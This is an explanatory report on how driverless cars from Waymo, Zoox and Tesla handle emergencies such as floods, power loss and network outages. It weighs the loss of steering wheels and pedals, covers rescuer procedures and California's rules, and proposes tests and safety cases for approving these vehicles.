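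Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move from the outer lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. The car moves forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, and would take about 17 seconds to travel 15 metres. In February 2026, Waymo said it had used the tool only in training.

Neither method would help a car that is still rolling down a mountain with failing brakes. Tesla's method could move a car that had stopped on a blind bend, but driving 500 metres to a lay-by at 10 mph would take 112 seconds. At a load of 2 kilowatts, that would use 62 Wh, nearly twice the one-minute reserve calculated earlier. The car would also need a working radio link the whole way, and mountains often block mobile signals.

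### Stuck three times in Atlanta

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in a Waymo during the flash flood of 20 May 2026. The newspaper reported that her commute, which normally takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. Knudsen said a customer service agent had to reverse it manually. About 15 minutes later, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a stop, stayed there for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. The third time, it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while other cars got through more easily in the shallower one. She said an agent reversed it again.

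Waymo says that nobody pilots its cars remotely, and it had told Markey three months earlier that none of its staff can start driving a car from a distance. Its account and the passenger's could both be true, because an agent may have suggested backing up and the ADS may have carried it out, which would feel like remote driving to a passenger. The 2 mph tool does not explain what she saw, because Waymo describes it as moving a car forward. Waymo logs every session, so its records could show what happened.

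I think the more important question is why the trip continued. After the first rescue, Waymo's staff knew that the car had driven into water during a storm. They could have kept it on dry ground and sent another vehicle, but the car continued and entered water twice more. An operator could end trips by default after any unplanned contact with deep water.

Help on the ground was much slower than help over the radio. A notification first gave an estimate of 54 minutes for roadside support. After Knudsen spoke to an agent, a car with a human driver collected her in about 20 minutes. In the underpass example, the water rises 2.25 centimetres a minute, or 45 centimetres in 20 minutes and 1.2 metres in 54, so a passenger may have to get out before anyone arrives.

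### Stop buttons and call buttons

A passenger in a Zoox can press "Pull Over" on a touchscreen. Staff then confirm the request over the intercom, and the car pulls over when conditions are safe, according to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025). The delay is useful on a cliff road, where an immediate stop could leave the car on a blind bend, but it is a serious drawback if the passenger can see floodwater that the ADS has missed.

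In Zoox's cars, an emergency button above each row of seats calls the company's staff, who can have the car pull over or contact the emergency services. The button does not call 911, the US emergency number, so a passenger whose life is in danger should also phone 911 directly. If the car's network link is down, the intercom may not work. A stop request should then take effect after a few seconds without confirmation, because staff may be unable to hear the passenger.

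The Cybercab disengages automated driving and parks if a passenger unbuckles a seat belt or if a door opens and stays open, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026). Tesla lists these as ways for rescuers to keep a car still. The guide does not explain how or where a moving car would stop, so passengers can't rely on opening a door to stop one.

### Getting out without power

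Both vehicles have mechanical door releases that work without electricity. In a Zoox, the passenger pulls an emergency handle beside the seats while pushing the adjacent door outwards. Powered doors keep working for about five minutes after a crash, until the 12-volt batteries run down, according to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025).

To get out of a Cybercab that has lost power, the passenger lifts the ordinary door handle past its first stop, then pushes the door out and up. The window may shatter if it is closed. The door is heavy and will not stay open, so the passenger has to hold it while climbing out. A frail passenger might not manage this alone.

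Water outside makes any outward-opening door harder to move. For a door one metre wide, with no water yet inside the car, the force is:

| Water above the bottom of the door | Force on the door |
|---|---|
| 20 cm | 196 newtons, about the weight of 20 kg |
| 40 cm | 785 newtons, about the weight of 80 kg |

Doubling the water's depth quadruples its force. In the underpass, the water takes only nine minutes to rise from the first level to the second, so passengers should leave while it is shallow and calm. In a fast current, wading out may be more dangerous than staying in the car, and someone who can see the flow needs to advise them.

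Zoox asks passengers to stay buckled in after an unexpected stop and to leave only on instructions from staff or an audio message. They may use the emergency handle if they have to get out and cannot reach anyone. This is good advice on a busy street, where people could step into traffic, but in rising water, waiting for instructions could keep them inside until the door is hard to open. The car should therefore store a spoken warning that it can play without a network when its sensors detect water approaching the doors.

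The usual choice of door can be wrong when a car stops beside a steep drop. Zoox opens only the kerb-side doors at roadside pick-ups and drop-offs. Where traffic keeps right, those doors are on the right, which is the side with the drop on some mountain roads. Before unlocking any door, the ADS needs to check for solid ground outside each one and for approaching vehicles, and tell passengers which side to use. If neither side is safe, passengers may be better off inside until somebody stops the traffic.

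### Disabling and moving a dead car

Rescuers first have to make sure the car will not drive off. An electric car is silent when stationary, so they cannot tell by listening whether it might move.

| Task | Zoox | Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Stop automated driving | Zoox staff do it, remotely or on site | Tesla staff do it, or rescuers open a door and keep it open |
| Cut the power | Rescuers have no method | Rescuers cut a cable loop |
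| Open a door from outside without power | Break the glass and pull the emergency handle | Reach the inside handle through the window |
| Tow | Flatbed, with skates under all four wheels | All four wheels off the ground |

Tesla tells rescuers to call its support line or speak through the car's outside speakers, block the car in on all sides where its cameras can see, and chock the wheels. To isolate the driving battery, rescuers cut a section out of the First Responder Loop, a cable under the bonnet. This opens the battery's contactors. For a complete shutdown, they also cut the negative cable of the 48-volt battery and wait two minutes.

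Reaching the loop can be difficult. If the car still has low-voltage power, Tesla has to open the bonnet remotely or send a team. If that power is gone, rescuers can release the bonnet with an external 48-volt supply, but the 12-volt jump packs that many crews carry will not work. A second loop, behind the trim next to the right-hand seat, looks like the best option for a crew that cannot contact Tesla. Cutting all the power silences the car's speakers, so the crew should have a phone line open first.

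Zoox gives rescuers less control over its car. Green lights show that the car is in autonomous mode, which only Zoox staff can switch off. A collision should disable the mode automatically, and an airbag deployment disconnects the high-voltage batteries within five seconds. If there has been no crash and a fire crew cannot contact Zoox, the crew can do little more than chock the wheels. Zoox included its response guide in its exemption request, and NHTSA (2026) has since exempted the vehicle from parts of eight safety standards for two years.

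People at the scene may also be able to take over a car that has ordinary controls. Waymo's remote staff can explain to police how to disconnect the power of its Jaguar cars or take manual control, according to Waymo's instructions for first responders. Zoox (2025) describes a red button in its converted Toyota test cars that restores normal driving.

A car without power is also harder to push. Rescuers can roll a Cybercab a short way with Tesla's help, but its parking brake comes on if the low-voltage supply runs low or the car rolls faster than 5 mph. The Zoox weighs 2,650 kilograms, and even the company's field team cannot release its parking brake. A brake that holds without electricity protects passengers on a slope, but it can keep a disabled car in the path of an ambulance. Crews in these cities need wheel skates on hand, or a tow truck that carries them.

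A flooded car remains dangerous after the rescue because its wet battery may catch fire. Tesla recommends raising the front of the car by about 30 centimetres to drain the water, checking the battery with a thermal camera, and storing the car outdoors at least 15 metres from anything that could burn.

### What California requires

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, and the emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

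During the December blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers spent an average of five minutes on each call to Waymo, ten times the new 30-second limit. But an agent can answer within that limit and still be unable to move the car, so a city should also record how long each blockage lasts.

Companies have two minutes to clear their cars from an emergency zone after an order, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. A car moving at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in that time, which is enough to get clear of the few blocks around a fire. A car stuck in gridlock or with a flat battery could not comply.

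Companies must also update their plans for first responders every year and meet requirements for training, two-way communication and access to manual override systems, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. It is unclear what a manual override means in a car with no steering wheel. If it means a phone call to the operator, it will fail in the same network outage that leaves the car stranded.

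### The joystick on the Cybercab's screen

In September 2026, two passengers, Matthew Skrzypczak and David Moss, posted videos of what looked like manual controls on a Cybercab's touchscreen. A grey box in the corner appeared to work as a joystick for driving forwards or backwards and steering, with buttons to stop the car and sound the horn. Neither passenger could make the car move, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). Both cars seemed to be at or near a Tesla charging station, so the controls may be meant for staff who need to line up a car with a charger.

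Tesla has confirmed only that rescuers can "request control of the vehicle" from its support staff and briefly move it to a safer place, according to its *Cybercab Rescue Sheet*. They must be in uniform and, according to the longer guide, ready to show identification to a camera on the car. Jalopnik, citing the news site InsideEVs, says this means manual controls inside the car. That may well be right, but Tesla's guide of June 2026 does not mention a joystick, and the videos do not show rescuers using one.

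Under Tesla's published terms, only uniformed responders can use these controls, so a passenger could not use them to escape a flood. They also would not help a car with a dead low-voltage supply, because the touchscreen goes blank and the brakes lock. Their most plausible use is to move a car that still has power but whose ADS will not drive, such as one blocking a fire engine. Tesla could show how useful they are for this by publishing how long a firefighter needs to get through, show a badge and move the car.

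## What is lost when the steering wheel and pedals are removed

On 3 September 2026, Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto the streets of Austin. Condon (2026) writes in *A Storm of Cybercabs* that the cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot take control in an emergency. Knutsson (2026) writes in *Tesla builds a car with no steering wheel. Now what?* that such a car "leaves no room for human correction". If the automated driving system fails to detect that a bridge on its map is gone, a passenger who does notice has no steering wheel or brake pedal to use.

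### How much the risk rises

The chance that a trip ends in an uncorrected error is

chance of a dangerous map mismatch × chance that the ADS misses it × chance that no person corrects it.

Suppose that 1 trip in 100,000 meets a dangerous mismatch, the ADS misses 1 in 50 of them, and a person at the wheel corrects half of those misses. The result is

1/100,000 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 1 in 10 million trips.

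Without a wheel and pedals nobody can make the correction, so the last factor becomes 1 and the risk doubles to 1 in 5 million trips. At Waymo's rate of half a million trips a week, that is one uncorrected error every 10 weeks instead of every 20. (The probabilities are invented.)

How much the risk rises depends only on the share of the ADS's misses that a person would have caught:

| Share of misses a person would have caught | Risk after removing the controls |
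|---|---|
| None | Unchanged |
| 10% | 1.1 times as high |
| 50% | Twice as high |
| 90% | Ten times as high |

The first row includes empty cars, such as the one the creek swept away in San Antonio, and cars whose passengers all sit in the back. Waymo's cars have steering wheels, but passengers must stay out of the driver's seat, so removing the wheel would not change how often someone corrects a moving Waymo.

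The claim has more force for a privately owned car, whose owner may sit behind the wheel. Even then, the owner has to be watching. Suppose that somebody is in the driver's seat on 90% of trips and watching the road on 30% of those, sees the hazard in time in half of the remaining cases, and responds correctly in 80%. That person catches

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = about 11%

of the misses, and removing the controls raises the risk by about 12%.

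A manufacturer can also offset the loss by improving the ADS. If a person would have caught half the misses, cutting the miss rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 restores the original risk. The manufacturer would have to demonstrate that improvement on the same rare hazards, because better handling of ordinary traffic would not offset the loss.

### Hazards that a person noticed first

People can sometimes recognise a danger from its context when software does not. The passenger whose Waymo sped up in freeway roadworks in May 2026 said he had seen the construction signs. In February 2026, a Tesla owner posted that his car "tried to drive me into a lake", according to Carscoops. Nobody appears to have verified the post, but a driver with a brake pedal could easily correct that kind of error.

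Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) argues that when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, a human driver would probably have stopped and stayed put. But a steering wheel would have helped the pedestrian only if someone had been in the driver's seat.

Data that Waymo published in 2020 give better evidence than single cases of how often people catch errors. They cover 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with trained drivers at the wheel. Whenever a driver took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. It counted 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted 29 more if the drivers had not intervened. On these figures, the drivers prevented about 62% of the contacts that would otherwise have happened.

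This strongly supports the claim, but these drivers were trained and paid to watch the road, so an ordinary owner would probably achieve far less than 62%. Waymo also expected none of the 47 events to cause severe injuries, so they are weak evidence about floods or missing bridges. The software has also changed a great deal since then.

Tesla's figures look more impressive but are harder to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), Teslas using the company's driver-assistance technology had one crash per 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, against roughly one per 963,000 miles for Teslas without it. The first figure reflects the software and the supervising driver together, so it does not separate the crashes the driver prevented from those the software avoided alone. Drivers may also use the technology mostly on easier roads.

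### How long it takes to take over

A person who has been reading or dozing needs time to regain control. TechNode (2025) cites a figure from the US regulator NHTSA of 2.3 seconds for the average response to an urgent alert, and Chinese guidelines that call for at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver taking over. Raffi Krikorian, who used to run Uber's self-driving car division, argues that drivers need "five to eight seconds to mentally reengage", according to TechRadar's *That's where the danger lies*.

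These times measure different things. Someone can grab the wheel in two seconds and still not understand why the car is swerving. The car meanwhile keeps moving:

| Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 116 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 seconds | 32 m | 74 m |
| 5 seconds | 69 m | 161 m |
| 8 seconds | 111 m | 258 m |
| 10 seconds | 139 m | 322 m |

Alerts also help drivers respond, but a driver who needs to override the ADS may not get one. If the ADS has missed the hazard, it gives no warning, and the driver has to look up at the right moment unprompted. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car's sensors detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her. The safety driver had been looking away and took the wheel with less than a second left. Somebody watching the road would probably have had time to brake.

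A steering failure on the cliff road would leave even less time to react. At 40 km/h on that bend, the car uses up its 0.8 metres of spare room in about 0.9 seconds. By the time a passenger who needs 2.3 seconds to grab the wheel had done so, the car would be more than 5 metres off its path. On a straight road, a car heading one degree off course takes about 4 seconds to drift the same 0.8 metres, so a quick passenger could still steer it back in time.

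### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui, and three students died. The car's driver-assistance system had been driving at Level 2, which requires constant supervision. Roadworks had closed part of the road and forced traffic into the opposite lane, according to Shen, who reports Xiaomi's statement. Gizmochina (2025) gives the sequence from the car's data:

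| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27:17 p.m. | The assistance system starts driving; the car is doing 116 km/h |
| 10:44:24 p.m. | The system detects an obstacle, warns the driver and begins to slow down |
| 10:44:25 p.m. | The driver takes over, steers left and brakes at 31% |
| 10:44:26 p.m. | The driver steers slightly right and brakes at 38% |
| 10:44:26–10:44:28 p.m. | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

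According to *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* (Lew, 2025), the system had issued earlier alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. The driver took over about a second after the obstacle warning, faster than NHTSA's average, but had too little time left. TechNode puts the time from warning to impact at three seconds or less, although the timestamps would allow up to four.

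At these speeds, the car covered roughly 90 metres in three seconds. A driver who took one second to react and then braked hard, at 8 m/s², would still have hit the barrier at about 40 km/h. If the car had braked that hard as soon as it detected the obstacle, it could have stopped in 65 metres, before reaching the barrier. Even with two seconds' warning, immediate full braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 km/h.

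The car did not brake that hard by itself, and its separate emergency-braking system was not designed to stop for barriers. A Level 4 system must handle such situations without relying on a driver. But if a similar failure happened in a car without pedals, nobody could brake, so removing the controls is safer only if the manufacturer also ensures that the car can brake hard enough for barriers by itself.

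An override can also make matters worse by switching off the automation. In many assistance systems, pressing the brake pedal ends automatic braking, so a light press may slow the car less than the software would have. It is unclear whether this happened in the Xiaomi. A car that keeps manual controls could avoid this by applying whichever braking command is stronger, the driver's or the software's.

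In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their motorway assistance might fail to recognise or respond properly to extreme situations, according to the OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025). The remedy was a software update.

### Too late to correct the car

Krikorian crashed his Tesla Model X while its Full Self-Driving system was driving him and his children through residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. He says the steering wheel "jerked one way, then the other", and that he turned it to take over just before the car hit a wall. By his account, his hands were on the wheel and he knew the system's weaknesses better than almost any owner. He does not know exactly what the software was doing, so his own steering may have contributed to the crash.

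TechRadar describes another crash, in Houston, in which a Cybertruck carrying Justine Saint Amour and her one-year-old child hit an overpass barrier. Saint Amour says Full Self-Driving was active beforehand, and her lawyer acknowledges that she disengaged it moments before the impact. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says the logs show she did so four seconds before. If he is right, she had less time than Krikorian thinks a driver needs to re-engage.

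Neither crash shows that a car without controls would have done better, because the software might have hit the barrier or the wall anyway. Drivers who correct the steering and continue home rarely make the news, so a collection of crashes will make overrides look less useful than they are.

### Drivers who followed the map anyway

The strongest reason to doubt that people would correct a driverless car's mistakes comes from drivers of ordinary cars. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) analysed English-language news reports from 2010 onwards, covering 158 serious incidents in which satellite navigation or a map app played a part. Experts in geography and computing classified each case. The incidents killed 52 people. Among the cases with enough information, 78% involved drivers from outside the area.

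Wrong or missing details about a road contributed to 53% of the cases whose technological cause the researchers could identify. For example, a map might show the road in the right place but lack its surface, width or clearance height. Missing or incorrect roads or other mapped objects were involved in 4%. The flooded bridge is similar to the first group, since its lanes match the map but its surface is no longer safe. Temporary blockages accounted for three cases.

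One driver who ended up in a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." A passenger visiting an unfamiliar city could easily trust a robotaxi in the same way.

Some of the deaths involved a missing bridge. Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, in September 2022 after his car fell about 20 feet into a creek. *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* (Schoenbaum, 2023) reports that the bridge had collapsed nine years earlier and that state troopers found no barriers or warning signs. His family claims in a lawsuit that Google Maps directed him there and that Google had received several reports of the collapse. The lawsuit includes emails from a resident who reported the collapse in September 2020.

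In November 2024, three people died near Bareilly, India, when their car fell from an incomplete bridge into the Ramganga river. Floods had destroyed part of the bridge earlier that year, and police said the navigation system had not recorded the change, according to Udayavani's *UP* (2024). Deccan Chronicle's *3 Killed in UP Bridge Accident, Google Maps Blamed* reports that the site lacked adequate barricades and warning signs.

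Reports differ on when the car fell. An agency report carried by Udayavani gives about 10 a.m. on the Sunday, while *Three cousins die after Google Maps 'told them to drive off unfinished bridge'* (Heren, 2024) describes a foggy Saturday night. The difference matters because a driver may have no chance to see a gap in fog, but one who misses it in clear daylight has probably trusted the map too much.

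Even in good light, a gap in the road is harder to see from the driver's seat than from a scanner on the roof. From an eye height of 1.2 metres, a five-metre gap 60 metres away spans 0.09 degrees, compared with 0.15 degrees from a scanner 2 metres up. Someone with good eyesight can make it out, but may mistake it for a shadow or a strip of new tarmac.

Rain and darkness were also factors in July 2026, when a family using Google Maps drove into a canal near Etawah in Uttar Pradesh. Five people were injured, according to the OECD's *Family Injured After Google Maps Navigation Error Leads Car Into Canal* (2026).

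These cases show that a person with full control of a car can still fail to notice that a map is wrong. They don't show what share of people fail, because the study did not count drivers who saw the danger and turned round. SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes a later Swiss project on such incidents, which favours giving drivers more responsibility. Its examples include cars and delivery lorries that keep getting stuck on a gravel hiking trail in Herisau that is closed to vehicles. Paying more attention to road signs would help there, but Paxson had no warning sign to see.

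A passenger would probably be worse than these drivers at spotting a hazard, because passengers have less reason to watch the road. But a passenger needs to catch only what the ADS has missed, and the two may miss different things. For example, a laser scanner can fail when light bounces off floodwater at a shallow angle, while a person can still notice a half-submerged signpost.

### Driving a stopped car out of danger

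Manual controls are more useful after the car has stopped, because the person has time to look around, understand the problem and decide what to do. Takeover research therefore barely applies. A passenger in the back can also climb into the driver's seat.

If the car is waiting at the edge of rising water on a 5% slope and the road behind is clear, an adult could reverse it 50 metres at 5 km/h in 36 seconds, leaving it 2.5 metres higher. At the earlier rate of 2.25 centimetres a minute, the water would take nearly two hours to rise that far. During the Atlanta flood, the car that came to collect a stranded passenger took about 20 minutes to arrive.

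If a driverless car with a steering wheel and pedals stops on a blind bend or in the path of an ambulance, a passenger with a driving licence could move it, as could a police officer if the operator allows it. After the San Francisco blackout, people had to retrieve about 60 Waymos, which is much simpler when the cars have ordinary controls.

Removing the controls increases the danger most in this situation, even in a robotaxi whose passengers never touch the wheel on a normal trip. Remote assistance can replace some of the lost control, but only while the network works and staff are free. The Cybercab's on-screen joystick would help only if Tesla let passengers use it.

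A steering wheel has limited value if the people on board cannot drive, for example because they are children, blind or drunk. On a flooded road, a frightened passenger might reverse into the current. After a collision, the car would also need to block manual driving until somebody had checked underneath it.

### When a wheel still works without power

Whether a steering wheel helps after an electrical failure depends on how it connects to the road wheels. In most cars, a steel shaft links them, and the brake pedal can push fluid to the brakes without electricity. In a by-wire car, the steering wheel and brake pedal only send electrical signals. Tesla's Cybertruck, for example, has a steering wheel but no mechanical link to the road wheels.

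| What has failed | Mechanically linked controls | By-wire controls |
|---|---|---|
| The automation computers only | Work normally | Work if they do not depend on those computers |
| The drive motor | Steer and brake, but the car can only coast | The same, while the low-voltage supply lasts |
| All low-voltage power, car moving | Steer and brake with much more effort | Do nothing |
| All low-voltage power, car parked | Turn the wheels, but may not release the parking brake | Do nothing |

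A mechanical steering wheel could therefore save the car on the mountain road after both low-voltage supplies fail, if somebody is already holding it or the road stays straight long enough for them to reach it. It protects against common-cause failures because a software fault or a flat battery cannot disable a steel shaft. An extra by-wire steering wheel offers no such protection, even if it reassures passengers.

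The controls matter less once a car has lost power and stopped. A person can steer while others push, but if the electric parking brake is on, the car will probably need a tow crew whether or not it has a steering wheel.

### The case for leaving the controls out

Passengers can also use controls when they should not. A child might turn the wheel, or a nervous adult might brake hard on a motorway because a lorry seems too close. In the first example, a person with a wheel prevents one uncorrected error per 10 million trips. If passengers wrongly took over on 1 trip in 10,000, and 1 in 1,000 of those takeovers caused an equally serious crash, that would add one crash per 10 million trips and cancel the benefit.

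Nobody has published these rates for driverless cars, so the calculation is inconclusive. But it shows that an override is worthwhile only if it causes very few crashes, because the errors it corrects are also rare. A manufacturer could lock the controls while the car is moving, which would prevent most misuse and still let someone drive a stopped car to safety.

Controls can also blur who is responsible for watching the road. Engineering professor Missy Cummings warned that people in self-driving cars can start "overtrusting the technology", according to Fortune (2023). If the car has a wheel, a passenger may assume that the ADS will handle everything, while the manufacturer assumes that the passenger will step in. A crash can then lead to an argument like the one over the four seconds in Houston. Without a wheel or pedals, the manufacturer cannot count on a passenger to drive, so it must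 design a fallback that works without one.

People who cannot drive because of age, disability or poor sight are among those who stand to gain most from driverless cars. A rule requiring a capable driver in the front seat would exclude them. It would also not make them safer in an emergency, since they could not use the controls.

Current crash records show that a car can handle everyday driving well without a person ready to intervene, and they are better evidence than any argument about what passengers might do. Waymo's fleet had 80% fewer injury-causing crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to Fortune. Those cars have steering wheels, but no passenger was using them to correct errors.

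A fleet's crash record is much weaker evidence about rare hazards than about ordinary crashes. If a car meets an unmarked missing bridge once every 100 million miles, the 6.34 million miles that Waymo had driven in Austin by September 2025 would include about 0.06 such encounters on average. A fleet could cut ordinary crashes by 80% and still be worse than people at recognising a missing bridge, and the crash totals would not show it.

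Many passengers want a last resort, however safe driverless cars are on average. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, seven in ten US adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, according to Condon. The survey did not test whether a steering wheel would change their minds. It would be reasonable to want one after seeing a robotaxi drive into water, but finding a wheel reassuring does not mean a passenger would use it correctly.

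### A last resort without a steering wheel

A passenger who spots floodwater ahead could press a button to make the ADS treat the road ahead as impassable. The car could then brake while following the lane, so the passenger would not need to steer. On the cliff road, the same button could make the car stop at the next safe place instead of on a blind bend.

The button has to act quickly. At 40 mph, the example car needs 62 metres to stop. If a passenger sees the water 100 metres away and takes two seconds to press the button, the car has travelled 36 metres and has 64 left. If the car then waits another 10 seconds for remote staff to confirm the request, it will reach the water long before they answer. A false alarm usually causes a needless stop, so the car should brake first and let staff cancel the request afterwards.

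Passengers in the back also need to see the road. A screen showing the forward camera view would help, but not much in darkness or muddy spray, and a sleeping passenger would still miss the hazard.

Manufacturers could provide simple controls for moving a stopped car at walking pace. These might unlock only when remote staff approve or the network has been down for two minutes, and the car would still brake for obstacles and would not enter deeper water. At 5 km/h, the car could reverse away from a flood and still stop within half a metre after detecting a person behind it, if it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s².

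## Testing the emergency response and deciding whether to approve it

An assessor needs to see the backup battery, depth limit and stop button each work in a car that has just developed a fault or reached a blocked road, rather than rely on the manufacturer's description. Most of these emergencies are easy to stage. A tester can pull a fuse, move a line on the map or switch off a radio, then record what the car does.

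### Five tests and what counts as a pass

The criteria in this table are engineering suggestions, and an assessor could defend stricter ones.

| Test | What the assessor does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Cuts each low-voltage supply in turn at 40 km/h on a downhill bend, using the weakest battery the operator allows | The car stays in its lane, stops where it planned to and sets its parking brake, with 100 Wh left for lights, radio and doors |
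| Map | Moves lanes and adds a bridge that does not exist, in the car's copy of the map | The car never enters an oncoming lane or the gap, and slows needlessly no more than once every 10 km |
| Water and closures | Floods a basin to various depths, and closes a lane with cones while a lorry merges | The car stays out of the closed lane and all water of unknown or excessive depth, but crosses at least 95% of puddles it can measure as shallow |
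| Network | Cuts the car's radio links as it nears a dark junction with a passenger on board | The car crosses safely or parks clear of the junction within two minutes, and plays its stored instructions |
| Many cars | Sends remote staff 20 requests a minute during a normal night shift, without warning | Staff answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds and all of them within two minutes |

Unplugging one of the two power supplies is the least severe way to test a power failure. The assessor should repeat the test with a short circuit, which can affect both supplies, and with a slowly falling voltage, which may make a computer restart several times before it fails for good.

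In the map test, the assessor should use both edited maps and recordings of roads that really changed, because the change detectors of 2021 did worse on real changes than on edited maps. The manufacturer should not know in advance which recordings will be used.

The assessor can run the water test without endangering the car. Ten centimetres of muddy water on a flat floor looks the same as a flooded dip, and the assessor can edit the map to show a dip there. The car fails if it drives in, even though the water is too shallow to damage it. Some of the shallow puddles should hide a hole. A Cybercab travelling at 5 mph with a safety monitor inside hit a water-filled pothole in an Austin car park in August 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

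A poor radio link can be harder for a car to handle than a lost one. If messages take 15 seconds to arrive, the car may keep waiting for an answer that will be out of date, so the assessor should test delays as well as a complete loss of the link.

The assessor can run the drill with many cars without blocking a city by sending recorded scenes to the real staff and measuring how long they take to respond, while a few dozen real cars practise leaving an area. City dispatchers should call the hotline during the drill, because California's limits (30 seconds to answer first responders, two minutes to clear an emergency zone) apply even during the worst emergencies.

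### What miles without a failure can prove

Companies usually support their safety claims with the distance their cars have driven. Suppose failures happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN). The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = 3 ÷ N (approximately).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide. The bound is

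3 ÷ 3.11 million = about one injury per million miles.

The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from the distance alone. The calculation also assumes that future driving resembles past driving. Tesla's driverless cars stay off motorways, and the highest speed before any of their 43 reported crashes was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Their record is therefore almost no evidence of how they would handle an emergency stop at 65 mph. New software also makes the record weaker evidence, because most of the miles were driven with an older version.

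For a rare hazard, the number of encounters matters more than the number of miles. If a car meets deep water across the road once every million miles (an invented rate), Tesla's cars would have met it about three times. Even if they stopped safely each time, the upper bound on the chance of failure per encounter would be 63%, since

(1 − 0.63)³ = 0.05.

To bring that bound down to 1%, the cars would have to handle about 300 encounters without a failure. Meeting that many on the road would take 300 million miles, or about 76 years at Tesla's 2026 pace. A team with a flooded basin could do 300 runs in a few weeks.

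The test runs have to differ from one another. Three hundred approaches to the same basin in the same light are closer to one test than to 300, because whatever hid the water once will probably hide it every time. Likewise, 600 cars in a single simulated blackout drill count as one blackout. Simulation can easily add millions of runs, but if the simulated laser scanner detects water better than the real one does, all of them may be wrong in the same way.

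### Building a safety case from the results

ISO 26262 is the standard for electrical and electronic faults. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that a car causes when nothing has broken, such as when a car with working sensors and brakes drives into a flood.

Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer should find the conditions that trigger such behaviour, such as muddy water or worn lane paint, and sort situations by whether they are known and whether the car handles them safely. For a known hazard, the manufacturer changes the design or narrows the operational design domain, then tests again. Unknown hazards are harder because the manufacturer has to search for them by driving in unfamiliar places, varying simulations at random and studying other companies' incidents. The manholes that flooded Oak Street are a plausible example of an unknown hazard.

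UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, puts the evidence into a safety case. This is a written argument in which each claim about safety rests on stated reasons and evidence. For an emergency response, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop safely after losing either supply | Short circuits on the track, analysis of the wiring | A single connector that feeds both steering motors |
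| The car stays out of water of unknown depth | 300 varied runs at the basin, recordings from storms | One car that detects deep water and drives in |
| Remote staff can cope with a blackout | An unannounced drill | Long queues on an ordinary Saturday |

The last column is used to check the argument after approval. UL 4600 calls for measurements, known as safety performance indicators, that show whether each claim still holds on the road. If a company claims that its cars recognise closed freeway lanes, a single car driving between the cones into a closed lane disproves the claim, and the company should restrict the fleet at once instead of waiting for more cases.

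UL 4600 requires an independent assessment but sets no numerical pass marks, so a manufacturer could write a coherent safety case around a weak target. For example, the target might be a backup power reserve that lasts 60 seconds on roads where the nearest lay-by is four minutes away. The assessor therefore has to challenge the targets as well as the test results.

US federal rules do not require a safety case for passenger cars. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes a draft House bill, the BUILD 250 Act, that would require one for driverless commercial vehicles. The safety case would cover backup systems and how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. The law firm considers the effort stalled for now. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have used independent assessors. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes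 Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that carmakers had told the agency few of them would join, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory.

### What NHTSA approved for Zoox

American manufacturers certify their own cars against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. If a design cannot comply, the manufacturer can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. On 30 July 2026, the agency granted Zoox a two-year exemption, starting the next day. It covers parts of the standards on defrosting (No. 103), windscreen wiping (104), lamps (108), rear visibility (111), brakes (135), interior impacts (201), glazing (205) and crash protection (208).

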